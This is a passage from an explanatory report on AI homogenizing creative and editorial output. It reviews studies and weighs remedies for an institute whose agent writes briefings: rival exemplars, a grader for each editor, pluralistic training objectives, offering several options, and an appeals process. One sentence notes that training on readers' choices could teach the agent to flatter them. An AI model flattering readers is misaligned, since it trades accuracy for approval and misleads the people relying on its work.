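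*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a similar pattern with metaphors. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with AI-supplied ideas, or with AI help only in explaining their own ideas. AI-supplied ideas made the metaphors more alike. Help with the explanations didn't detectably reduce the variety of the metaphors, though it made the explanations more similar in style.

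Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. With AI-supplied ideas, this advantage was too small to detect. The change in the advantage wasn't statistically significant either, so the experiment is only weak evidence that AI erased the advantage. The evidence for the result across all participants is much stronger.

AI-supplied ideas also raised the ratings of individual metaphors, so a writer has a good reason to use them even if the group's work becomes less varied. A team that judges each briefing separately won't notice the loss of variety.

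Earlier experiments had similar results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than human ones in all five datasets it covered, though the size of the difference varied enormously. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike.

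The effect depends on what the AI contributes. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people whose AI assistant asked them questions ended up with more varied ideas than they started with. None of these experiments used a feedback loop with expert exemplars, so they can't show how much variety such a loop would remove.

### Whose opinions models reflect

Uniform output may reflect some groups' views better than others'. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. The models' answers didn't match the population's well, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models reflected worst. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch.

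These were early models, and a multiple-choice poll is a poor guide to how an agent would write a briefing. But a later paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), found a related problem that better instructions may not solve. When models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, they could describe the right spread of answers but gave the same answer more than 94% of the time. So an agent could correctly report that 40% of editors prefer style B and still never use it.

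Dong and Yakura tested whether a model could stand in for a varied group of people. They gave three models each participant's background, including age, education and first language, and asked them to write metaphors as that person. The best model's metaphors were only 75.3% as varied as the ones people wrote without AI. Making the models' word choices more random helped somewhat, but at the highest setting about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish. To learn what an editor from another tradition would accept, the institute should ask such an editor rather than a model.

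### When one standard is better

Many kinds of work benefit from a single standard. A court can reject a filing that is in the wrong form, and someone with signs of a stroke should get the same urgent advice whichever agent they ask. House style helps readers quickly find the recommendation in every briefing. Consistency also makes it easier to treat similar requests alike and to notice when the agent gets one wrong.

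When readers disagree, always writing in the majority's preferred style may be a better policy than matching the split. Suppose 60% of readers prefer style A, 40% prefer B, and the agent doesn't know who will read each briefing. If it always writes A, 60% of readers get the style they prefer. If it writes A 60% of the time, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So the institute should want the collapse in the earlier calculation if it cares only about satisfying as many unknown readers as possible.

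Variety is more valuable when someone will compare several drafts, when people read many briefings on the same subject, or when the agent can find out who the reader is. An agent that knows which style each reader prefers can satisfy all of them.

Somebody has to be responsible for a single standard, even if not everyone agrees with it. A crisis line whose experts disagree, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did, still needs to choose one policy. It should treat that policy as a decision it can revise rather than as the profession's settled opinion.

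The institute could apply one standard to accuracy, sources and layout, and allow different approaches to thin evidence. Before training, the editors should decide which requirements are fixed, because a single overall reward does not separate safety rules from matters of taste.

### Keeping more than one standard

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways a model could serve people who disagree. It could present every reasonable answer (Overton pluralism), faithfully take a particular perspective on request (steerable pluralism), or give different answers in the same proportions as a chosen population (distributional pluralism). At the institute, the agent could put both editors' positions in one briefing, write to the standard of whichever editor the reader chooses, or write 60 briefings in style A and 40 in style B.

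The best option depends on the reader. A minister's adviser may want to see both positions, but someone with five minutes before a vote may want only one. Getting the proportions right across 100 briefings doesn't help a person who reads just one.

#### Exemplars from rival traditions

The simplest remedy is to collect exemplars from people who do good work in different ways. The institute could ask editors at an organisation that never makes recommendations to choose ten of its briefings, then add these to the exemplars and label them with the readers they suit. For each draft, the agent should see exemplars from only one tradition, since a mixture might lead it to blend the two or copy whichever example is closest to the request.

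This costs little to run, but the institute needs editors who can recognise good work in the other tradition, because its own editors might choose the briefings most like their own.

The evidence is mostly indirect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, human planners introduced variety that later AI stages preserved, so exemplars with a different approach might also add variety. But in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, prompts full of good writing didn't remove the models' habits. Exemplars may change the structure of a briefing more easily than its prose.

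#### A grader for each expert or group

Using a separate grader for each editor prevents a majority from outvoting the same editor every time. Hirota and colleagues' graders usually predicted an expert's scores better when they were given that expert's own past scores, which is fairly direct evidence for this approach. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods for training separate reward models for individuals and for adapting a model to a group with a small amount of data.

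The main drawback of giving each editor a separate grader is the extra labelling. Suppose the institute tests one grader on 40 bad drafts and finds a specificity of 0.70, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If it divides those drafts among three editors' graders, each gets about 13, and the standard error rises to nearly 13 points. To keep the original precision, each editor would have to label as many drafts as all three did before.

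The graders also need testing on drafts that the editors disagree about. If the editors agree on 80% of drafts, a grader that has learned only the first editor's standard could still match the second editor 80% of the time. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar problem with models that make decisions for organisations. In one field, models made correct decisions about equally often, even though some followed an organisation's way of deciding much more closely than others. A model can therefore be highly accurate while applying somebody else's standard.

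Someone still has to combine the graders' verdicts or choose between them. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives. This takes less compute to run, but if the model leaves out a community's view, there is no separate answer for that community that would reveal the omission.

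#### Training towards a spread of judgements

A team that controls the training can change the objective. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a reward for variety, so that the optimal model matches the split in raters' preferences. In theory, if 60% of raters preferred style A and 40% preferred style B, the model would produce the two styles in those proportions, however likely it was to produce each style before training.

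The simplest version of the method made one small model's text unreadable because it also spread probability over an enormous number of meaningless answers. Xiao and colleagues fixed this by applying the new objective only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. On two small models, the revised method reduced the mismatch between their preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%. But a reward model may misrepresent the raters' preferences, and limiting the method to likely answers could exclude the unfamiliar work that a team wants to protect.

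GX-Chen and colleagues instead set a threshold for good work and adjust the rewards so that, at the optimum, every answer above it is equally likely. If styles A and B both pass, the agent would write in each half the time, even though 60% of editors prefer A. They report that this improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules.

That method suits a pass/fail standard, since the institute may not care which of two acceptable briefings it gets. It also makes the threshold very important, because if the grader wrongly passes an empty briefing full of confident claims, training will push the model toward making that briefing as likely as the good ones. Both methods require training expertise and access to the model's weights, so they are a poor first choice for a team of three editors.

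#### Letting people choose

The institute could instead ask for several options and let someone choose. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for about five answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. Human judges, using a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), also rated the outputs as more varied, with scores rising from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

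Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, since a plain list, without probabilities, scored 2.93. The probabilities seem to have helped more with poems and stories, where a plain list scored only 2.07 and 2.76. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all the answers at once. The institute should probably try a plain list first.

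Rewording the request also takes little effort, but it may not produce new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts, such as asking the model to avoid clichés. The best prompts reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

An editor who spends ten minutes reading a briefing would need 50 minutes to choose among five, so the agent could offer five short outlines and write only the chosen one in full. The editor would also be deciding at the planning stage, where human decisions worked best in Li and colleagues' experiment.

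Readers' choices shouldn't automatically become the new standard, though, because training on them could teach the agent to flatter its readers. Giving readers a choice also doesn't help if every option has the same fault, so the editors should check that the five outlines differ in more than wording.

#### A way to overturn the standard

All these remedies depend on somebody having already recognised the rival standard as good. The institute also needs a way to discover when its current standard is wrong. It could let any editor defend a rejected draft to readers who haven't seen the grader's score or the other editors' verdicts. It could also reserve two drafts in every thirty for approaches that the current guidance discourages.

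The evidence for an appeals process is the weakest of all, because it comes from studies of related problems. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study changed their criteria after seeing new outputs, and the maintainers in *DoGBench* often accepted criteria they hadn't thought of. Both results suggest that experts can recognise a better standard when they see it, but neither study tested whether an appeals process would help them find one.

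The test has to use something other than the existing rubric. Suppose one editor thinks briefings in question-and-answer form would be more useful, but the grader fails them for not starting with the main finding. The institute could write briefings on 20 topics in both forms from the same sources, check both for accuracy, and ask advisers which they would rather use. If advisers prefer the new form for 15 of the 20 topics, the result is unlikely to be luck.

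The editors would then have to replace some exemplars, revise the rubric and relabel old drafts that had failed only because of their form. That is a lot of work, and an institute that reopened its standard every month would lose the benefits of having one. It could hold such a test twice a year, or sooner if an editor finds several rejected briefings that readers would have preferred.
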